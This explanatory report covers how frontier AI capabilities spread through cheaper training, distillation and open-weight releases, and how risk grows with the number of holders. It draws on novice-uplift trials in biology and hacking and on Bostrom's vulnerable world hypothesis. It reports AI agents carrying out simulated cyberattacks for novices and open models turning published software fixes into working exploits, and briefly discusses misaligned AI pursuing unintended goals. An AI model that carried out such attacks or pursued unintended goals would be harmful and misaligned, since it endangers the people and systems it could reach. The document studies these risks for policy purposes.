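The finding of diminishing returns applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) notes that the researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from artificial data or choose what to learn from, since these might acquire skills that no human has. A small advantage could also decide the outcome when two models compete directly, as in a game.

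The MIT group has since qualified its conclusion. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that cheap models always converge with the best ones on a measure that has an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. On a measure with no limit, they usually don't, unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing). For example, a software engineer who wants correct code for tasks that take a few hours will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, but an engineer who wants to hand over the longest task possible will always want the expensive one.

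Many dangerous capabilities may add little further harm once they pass a certain threshold, such as when a model can reliably lead a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect many low-budget developers to reach such thresholds eventually. Other dangerous capabilities have no obvious limit, such as how many targets a model can attack at once or how well it adapts to defenders, so the largest developers could keep their advantage in these.

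Catching up can still take a long time. If two developers start with equal budgets and efficiency improves 7.8-fold a year for both, as in the last row of the table above, but only one increases its budget, by 3.6-fold a year, the constant spender will reach the other's year-five capability after about eight years and its year-ten capability after about 16. The wait for each new capability therefore grows, from about three years to about six in this example, even though the difference in test scores may be shrinking throughout. Any fixed capability still comes within reach eventually, provided that efficiency keeps improving.

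### Distillation

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, falling costs alone would leave most followers further behind than they are. Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. At the sixfold rate, they should reach each capability about 15 months after the leaders, but most measurements put open-weight models between three and ten months behind. Efficiency may be improving faster than that, since at fiftyfold a year the same shortage of computing power would put them only seven months behind. Otherwise, the followers must be getting help from the leaders' work.

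Frontier capabilities spread partly because other groups copy the ideas behind them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release, several other companies had produced their own reasoning models.

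Distillation copies abilities more directly. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The amount of data needed can be modest. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller ones.

Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's capability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

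#### What developers reported in 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, roughly 25 times as many as it took to distil DeepSeek-R1. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reported that one actor had allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked so well. The accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and the number of prompts or tokens doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

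Analysts disagree about how much distillation explains the short lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the chip and AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues that secrets never last because rivals identify each advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap, and that distillation speeds this up. Epoch AI is more doubtful. It found patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power a company needs by several times, but thought it unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Reasoning skills in particular seem to need large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower has to do for itself. A leader can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it private.

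Epoch AI's view fits the evidence better for general ability. But Epoch AI also found that distillation can save much more computing when a company wants only a narrow skill. On a set of mathematics problems, it reduced the computing needed by several orders of magnitude. Someone who wanted a model for one dangerous purpose would likewise not need to copy the original's other abilities.

### How far open models lag behind

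Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of actors that have it no longer depends on how many could train it. Several groups have tried to measure the lag between the first model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to do so. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, much like the method of Ho and colleagues. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own hacking tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

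| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |

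Estimates of the lag vary partly because they depend on what counts as catching up. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI treated an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Open models trailed by an average of eight points, which suggests a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI has found that the best models gain about 14 points a year.

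The lag between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so Raschka's figure for the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Over longer periods, SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, and the others then work out how it was done. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Later, in 2024, the lag briefly disappeared on Epoch AI's index when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model, but it returned when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

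#### Hacking

Open models' lag in hacking is more relevant to catastrophe than their lag in general ability, and it seems to be somewhat longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it had fewer tests of this kind.

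AISI's tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so open models were catching up on hacking. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four over a similar period, but Epoch changed its method in between, and its uncertainty range for the earlier figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months. Neither change is good evidence of a lasting trend. A third estimate for hacking, by Lyptus Research, was 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

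#### Private tests and unreleased models

Open models are further behind the frontier on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, than on public ones. By one count across 17 tests in 2026, they were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI says open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to do well on public tests. Some of the difference could come from how the models are run, because testers often use outside hosting companies for open models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

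All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Developers can have a model for some time before they release it, and they keep some of their most capable models private for safety or commercial reasons. When a private model is the first to reach a given level of capability, the true lag starts with that model and is longer than the measured one, though outsiders can't say by how much.

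For a dangerous capability, a lag of about six months, and perhaps as much as ten, seems a better estimate than three months. The three- and four-month figures come from general tests that use public questions and a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. The three estimates for hacking all fall between four and seven months. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything but hacking.

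#### Why a steady lag still spreads every capability

If open models stay six months behind the frontier, they never catch up, but they reach every level of capability six months after the frontier does. The newsletter Interconnects calls this "a state of perpetual catch-up". This is a commercial problem for open-weight developers. For a society with a risk budget, it means that a few companies can be the only ones with a dangerous capability for about six months, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

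By October 2026, open-weight models were capable of serious cyberattacks. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software companies often publish the code for such fixes before users receive the update.

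The lag could lengthen if fewer companies released their model weights. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta, once the most prominent supporter of open weights, has wavered. The number of developers would still grow as training became cheaper, but they would be companies with millions of dollars to spend, and each could monitor its own users. Other actors could also gain these capabilities by stealing the weights, which Pilz and colleagues consider a risk from states and major terrorist groups.

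### Who can run the largest open models

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 13 of them. Compressing the weights to half a byte each usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, but they then fit on seven chips, and a standard server has eight. A graphics card for a home computer rarely has more than 32 gigabytes.

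A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy such a server. Others can rent one or pay a hosting company to run the model. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, at the developers' advertised prices. Its figure for the closed models it used as a comparison was $85.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips only partly holds the capability, because the company that owns the chips can close the account. But that company may not know what its customer is doing, and a customer it turns away can take the same weights to a competitor. The developer of a closed model has much more control, because nobody else can offer the model without its consent.

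People who run models on home computers get frontier capabilities only when smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Small models recall fewer facts and do better on familiar tests than in general use, so a particular dangerous skill could take longer to reach home users.

The number of actors with a given capability tends to rise in jumps. Suppose three companies reach a dangerous capability level. Six months later an open model matches them, and 10,000 organisations have the servers to run it. Within another year, a smaller model brings the same capability to a million home computers. Over those 18 months, each actor's equal share of a 1% yearly risk budget would fall from a one in 299 chance to one in 995,000, and then to one in 99.5 million.

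## Does each new holder add as much risk as the last?

The calculations so far have mostly given every actor the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, as Sotos's model does. But a million people who download a model to their home computers won't be equally dangerous. Nearly all of them would never try to hurt anyone, and most of those who tried would fail. For deliberate attacks, a better estimate multiplies each holder's chance of making an attempt in a given year, a, by the chance that the attempt succeeds, s, and adds up the results:

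total risk ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_N s_N

This is accurate while the total is small. For larger totals, the earlier method of multiplying together each holder's chance of a safe year still applies.

Suppose a capability has 1,000 holders. One of them has a 10% chance of attempting an attack this year and a 5% chance of succeeding if it does, so its chance of a successful attack is 0.5%. Each of the other 999 has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack and a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding if it does, which makes its risk one in ten million. Together, those 999 add about 0.01%, bringing the total to 0.51%, and the first holder accounts for 98% of it. If a risk budget of 1% is divided equally, each holder's share is 0.001%. The first holder's risk is 500 times that share, while the risk from each of the others is a hundredth of it.

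An attack usually has several stages, such as planning, getting the materials and carrying it out. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, s is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With five stages and an even chance at each, s is about 3%, and a model that made one stage certain would double it to about 6%. But if one stage has a one in 1,000 chance because some material is very hard to get, s cannot exceed one in 1,000, however much a model helps with the other stages.

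In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done, then estimated how AI would change each factor. No single factor explained most of the increase in risk. AI seemed to increase the numbers of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success. They advise against relying on the exact figures, partly because most of the estimates came from language models standing in for experts. For the one scenario that nine human experts assessed, the estimates varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts than for the chances of success, which suggests that experts know less about how many people would try.

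### Three ways the total can grow

If new holders are a random sample of the same population as the existing ones, total risk rises in proportion to the number of holders until that risk gets large. If one holder in every thousand is dangerous, 10,000 holders include ten dangerous ones and carry about ten times the combined risk of 1,000 holders. The equal-risk formula gives the same pattern.

Total risk levels off if the people with both motive and means get access early. A group that wants to carry out an attack has more reason than most to seek a new capability, so it may be among the first thousand holders, and later holders will mostly be harmless. A state that could already build the weapon without a model adds little risk by acquiring one. Total risk may start rising again, because other people can become willing to attack and a better model can give more of those who are willing the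 ability to do it.

Total risk rises in a step if the first holders are vetted institutions. A thousand companies and government laboratories that check their staff and supervise their work may add almost nothing to the risk. Once someone publishes or steals the model, unvetted people can get it within days. The step is large only if some of them want to carry out an attack and had no other source of equally good help.

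The table illustrates the three patterns with the two kinds of holder from the example above.

| Holders | In proportion: one dangerous holder per 1,000 | Levelling off: one dangerous holder, among the first 1,000 | Step: first 1,000 vetted, one dangerous holder soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51% | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Even in the columns with only one dangerous holder, the total keeps rising slowly. At 50,000 holders, the ordinary ones together pose as much risk as the dangerous one. The total therefore levels off only if ordinary holders are extremely safe and dangerous ones are rare.

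The risk from deliberate misuse could follow more than one of these patterns over time. Releasing an open-weight model would produce a step, and the risk from that capability level might then level off as the people who most wanted the model finished downloading it. A smaller model that ran on home computers could cause another step, but only if some would-be attackers couldn't previously afford to rent a server.

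### Accidents and loss of control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Misalignment risk does not depend on motive. Every developer that runs a sufficiently capable system is in effect making an attempt, so *a* is close to one, and *s* is the chance that the developer's safeguards fail. Developers differ in care and skill, but probably by much less than a terrorist differs from an ordinary user. If newcomers train their own models and take about as much care as existing developers, total risk will rise roughly in proportion to the number of developers.

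Total risk could also rise faster than the number of developers. Grey and Segerie describe competition as a risk amplifier, because it pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly. A new competitor may therefore increase the risk that all the others take. Suppose five developers each run a 0.05% yearly risk, for a total of 0.25%. If another five join and the added pressure doubles everyone's risk to 0.1%, the total rises to 1%, which is four times the risk from twice as many developers.

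For a fixed capability level, accident risk may level off as more developers reach it. Developers that get there a year after the leaders can learn from the leaders' mistakes, if the leaders publish them. Frontier companies are the first to run each new kind of system, so a few leading developers may add more to the risk of losing control than many followers do.

Publishing a model's weights could also suddenly increase the risk that each new holder adds. Few of the new holders would have a safety team, and some would run experiments the original developer had decided were too risky.

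### Does AI make novices capable?

Whether misuse risk rises in steps depends heavily on whether a model can enable an untrained person to succeed. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This result did not show whether a novice with such a model could do the experts' work, so researchers began running controlled trials.

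#### Biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other half had only the internet.

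Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further at nearly every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

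So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial therefore doesn't show how many novices could succeed outside it, with or without AI.

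The result seemed to suggest that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' lab notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with planning on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 used a workable plan in their final attempt. The models had often given wrong advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded, which is much better than the original result implied, although some of the people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

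AI helped novices much more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on sets of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, and ten people supplied all the results on the written tests. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

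#### Hacking

A hacker does not need a laboratory, so advice should be easier to act on. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Everyone attempted simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, and half the participants had AI tools. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant.

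AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills or enough encouragement to keep going. If so, AI could raise both the chance that a person attempts an attack and the chance that the attack works, and the two terms in the sum would rise together.

Those results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can act on a computer instead of only giving advice. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no expert knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck, so anyone able to install the program could have done the same.

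The tests show how quickly the human skill needed can fall, although the systems under attack had no one defending them and AI may also help defenders. Money can also replace some skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated attacks. Letting a model use ten times as much text to work through an attack improved its results by up to 59%, and the person running it needed no particular technical skill.

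### More capable models, or more capable people?

A model can raise the total risk by making skilled people more successful or by making unskilled people capable, and the second effect can be much larger. For example, suppose that in a population of a million, a hundred people each have a 10% chance per year of attempting an attack. One person in a hundred has the skill to succeed 5% of the time, and everyone else always fails. If skill is as common among the would-be attackers as among the rest, one of them has it, and the yearly risk is 0.5%. A model that triples the success rate of skilled people raises the risk to 1.5%. A model that brings everyone else up to the original skilled level raises it to 39%, because all hundred would-be attackers could now succeed.

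This is why a model's score on an expert test can be a poor guide to risk. The models in the laboratory trial beat most experts on written questions, but they had at most a modest effect on how many novices could do the work. If AI multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.4, the total would rise by about 40%, the same as if 40% more people had the original chance. The results for hacking agents suggest a much bigger change. People with no expertise could complete tasks that nearly everyone in the trial had failed, because the model did the work itself.

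Biological work still requires someone to handle the materials, which limits what AI agents can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that automated laboratories, design tools and DNA synthesis may turn some of these physical obstacles into information problems. If that happened, the number of people capable of a biological attack could also rise suddenly, and trials in which novices did all the physical work themselves might give little warning.

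### Motive, materials and skill

There is a reasonable case that the spread of AI capabilities matters less than the arithmetic suggests, because very few people want to cause mass destruction, and those who do would need materials and equipment as well as advice. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cautions that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials.

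Forecasters also expect these obstacles to offset much of the effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

People also disagree about how scarce the relevant skill is. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, or in days with supervision, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities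 awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

If hundreds of thousands of people already have the basic skills and none has caused a catastrophe, something other than a lack of skill is probably keeping the risk low. This strengthens the case that few people have the motive. Giving the same skills to more people would then add less risk than it first appears, as long as the newcomers are just as unwilling to cause harm.

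Even if only a very small fraction of holders are dangerous, a large number of holders can create a substantial risk. If one person in a million had a 10% yearly chance of attempting an attack and a 5% chance of succeeding, a model available to a million people would create a yearly risk of a successful attack of about 0.5%. If it were available to 100 million, the risk would be 39%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the number of people in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

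The clean record of trained biologists doesn't show that many more people could safely have the same capabilities. Suppose a million people with laboratory training had gone 20 years without causing a catastrophe. Even if each of them had a one in ten million chance of causing one every year, there would be about a 14% chance of such a record. If 100 million people each posed that risk, we would expect ten catastrophes a year. If the risk per person were a hundredth of that, or one in a billion, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be almost 10% a year.

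This comparison could be wrong in either direction. Most people with a home computer have no laboratory, so they would face obstacles that trained biologists do not. But biologists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong, so people who got the same ability from a model might be more likely to misuse it. Lacking a laboratory is no obstacle to attacks that require only a computer, although far fewer of those attacks could plausibly be catastrophic.

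Skilled people may also be more dangerous with AI than novices. A scientist starts with a much higher chance of success, so even a modest improvement can add more risk. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, though this does not establish that any of them intended harm. So far, the industry fully agrees only on measuring help to low-skilled people, though several companies also have thresholds for help to experts.

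On present evidence, a lack of motive and materials probably limits biological attacks more than a lack of advice does. These limits give less reason for confidence about the future, because the number of people with access to advice can grow a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has shown that the share willing to attack is small enough to offset that growth.

### When equal shares are good enough

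Equal allowances suit a small group of developers with similar models and safety practices. Accidents are the main concern in such a group, every developer adds some risk, and a regulator would struggle to prove that one deserved a much larger share than another. If one developer is far more careless than the rest, the regulator can examine it directly because the group is small.

For deliberate misuse, the riskiest holders usually matter more than the rest. In the example with 1,000 holders, making the 999 ordinary ones ten times safer would lower the total risk only from 0.51% to about 0.50%, while halving the dangerous holder's chance of success would lower it to 0.26%. Tighter limits on everyone would mainly burden people who pose almost no risk, and the one person who intends to attack would ignore the limits.

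This works only if someone can identify the dangerous holders. Suppose a hundred of a million people are dangerous, and a screening test is right 99% of the time about both dangerous and harmless people. It would flag 99 dangerous people along with about 10,000 harmless ones, and the one it missed would still add 0.5% a year. A company that provides access through its own service can investigate the flagged accounts. A developer that publishes its weights can only estimate the average risk across everyone likely to download the model and multiply it by the number of people, so the number of holders matters again, even though almost none of them poses the average risk.

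## When is the allowance smaller than people could keep to?

A limit on each holder's risk works only if the holders can and will keep to it. With a million holders and a risk budget of 1% a year, each holder's equal share is about a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Nearly everyone would accept that limit, but few people could honestly promise that they will never suffer a violent delusion, join an extremist movement or let someone dangerous use their computer. Anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe will ignore the limit.

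Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines the extreme case, in which a technology puts mass destruction within reach of so many people that someone is almost certain to cause it. The paper covers technology in general and does not discuss risk budgets.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

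LessWrong traces the worry, which predates its name, to a 1945 speech in the House of Lords. Speaking after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society must destroy itself.

Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop a person or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. The world also has limited capacity for global governance and no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states have diverse motives, and while many largely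 pursue money, power, status or comfort, a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction, reasoning that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent destruction on this scale.

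#### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

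In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. The government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After the first cities were destroyed, governments could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but not all. Law and order collapse in Bostrom's pessimistic version, while in his optimistic one people abandon the cities and the authorities enforce the bans with informants, police raids and executions.

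Some people might spread the secret with good intentions, such as a physicist who believed the ban was doing more harm than good. Bostrom and two colleagues had earlier named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, someone will probably misjudge it and go ahead. Open weights create the same problem. If a hundred developers each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model was safe to publish, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would publish it.

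Nothing known in 1933 ruled out a nuclear bomb that was easy to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the whole surface. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

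### Easy harm and extreme harm

Easy nuclear weapons are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. A technology creates one if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can qualify even if it is harder to use.

Bostrom illustrates this with two technologies that take equal effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not be a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill also needs a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably not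 last more than a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

The difference is how many successes devastation requires. If an average of three teams succeeded each year, independently, the chance of at least one success in a given year would be 95%. With the biological agent, one success is enough, so the chance of devastation would also be 95%. If devastation required 300 bombs, its chance in any year would be practically zero at the same rate of success. But if one person could make a bomb in an afternoon, hundreds of people might each destroy a city without ever having met.

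#### Small harms that add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage because it benefits them, and together they devastate civilisation without anyone having to want that. Bostrom's example is a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that ordinary driving and farming would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees. He suspects that saving less than 1% of their income might be enough to tempt half of humanity into an action that would be ruinous if that many people took it.

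Individual allowances suit this kind of harm well. An authority can set a safe total for emissions and divide it up. Someone who emits twice their quota barely affects the outcome, and the authority can fine them afterwards. The hard part is getting enough states to agree. With a Type-1 technology, however, one person who breaks the limit may cause the entire catastrophe, and no later penalty can undo it.

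Bostrom describes two other ways a technology could devastate civilisation. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous, such as launching a nuclear first strike before the enemy does. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be an example, if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In a Type-0 vulnerability, even well-coordinated and well-meaning people cause the devastation by using a technology whose danger they have underestimated. An AI accident could be either type, depending on whether competition or an honest mistake caused it.

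### Where a per-actor limit stops working

The point at which limits fail can be calculated. Let *r* be the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual, and let *c* be the yearly chance that one of them causes a catastrophe if they hold the capability. Assume that everyone else is so careful that they add no risk at all. With N holders drawn at random from the population, the total yearly risk is about N × r × c while it is small. It stays within a budget B only if

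r × c ≤ B/N

The right-hand side is the equal allowance. Once it falls below r × c, the total risk exceeds the budget, and a stricter limit cannot help because the people who obey limits have no risk left to cut. The society can have at most B/(r × c) holders without exceeding the budget.

Nobody has measured r, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. At a rate of one in a million, a random group of a million people has about a 63% chance of including at least one such person. The table illustrates how many holders would fit within a budget of 1% a year at his figure and at a much lower one.

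| Yearly chance that a destructive holder succeeds (c) | Most holders if one person in a million is destructive | Most holders if one in 100 million is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 100 million | More than the world's population |

The two unknowns matter equally. If a better model made destructive people ten times as likely to succeed, the society could allow only a tenth as many holders within the same risk budget.

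Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, mental illness or curiosity. If everyone has the same tiny chance, the total risk is about the same as if a few people were set on destruction and the rest were harmless. But when the risk is spread evenly, even a conscientious person may be unable to keep to an allowance of one in 100 million.

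A society can also exceed its risk budget long before it has a Type-1 vulnerability. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies that make devastation extremely likely, but a risk of 2% a year is already twice the budget in this example. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 87%. Bostrom's definition sets no period within which devastation must be extremely likely, so it is unclear whether such a slow danger would count.

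### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed. Bostrom considers four ways to protect it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from restricting development or changing motives on their own.

Stopping all technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. Bostrom regards this as unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers a narrower kind of restraint, which he calls differential technological development. For example, scientists could avoid research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make bombs easier to build, and put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks. This can give people time to develop a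 defence, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

#### Why changing motives may achieve little

A few apocalyptic people may be enough to cause devastation, so persuading most of them to change may not help. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many destructive people a new technology would require, so he assumes the number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, with each tenfold range about equally likely. If the residual has 8,000 members, halving it prevents devastation only when the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which accounts for about 8% of the risk on these assumptions.

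He is more hopeful about the early years of a technology, when only specialists can use it. If only workers in a particular kind of laboratory can make a dangerous pathogen, their employers can screen them.

#### What preventive policing would require

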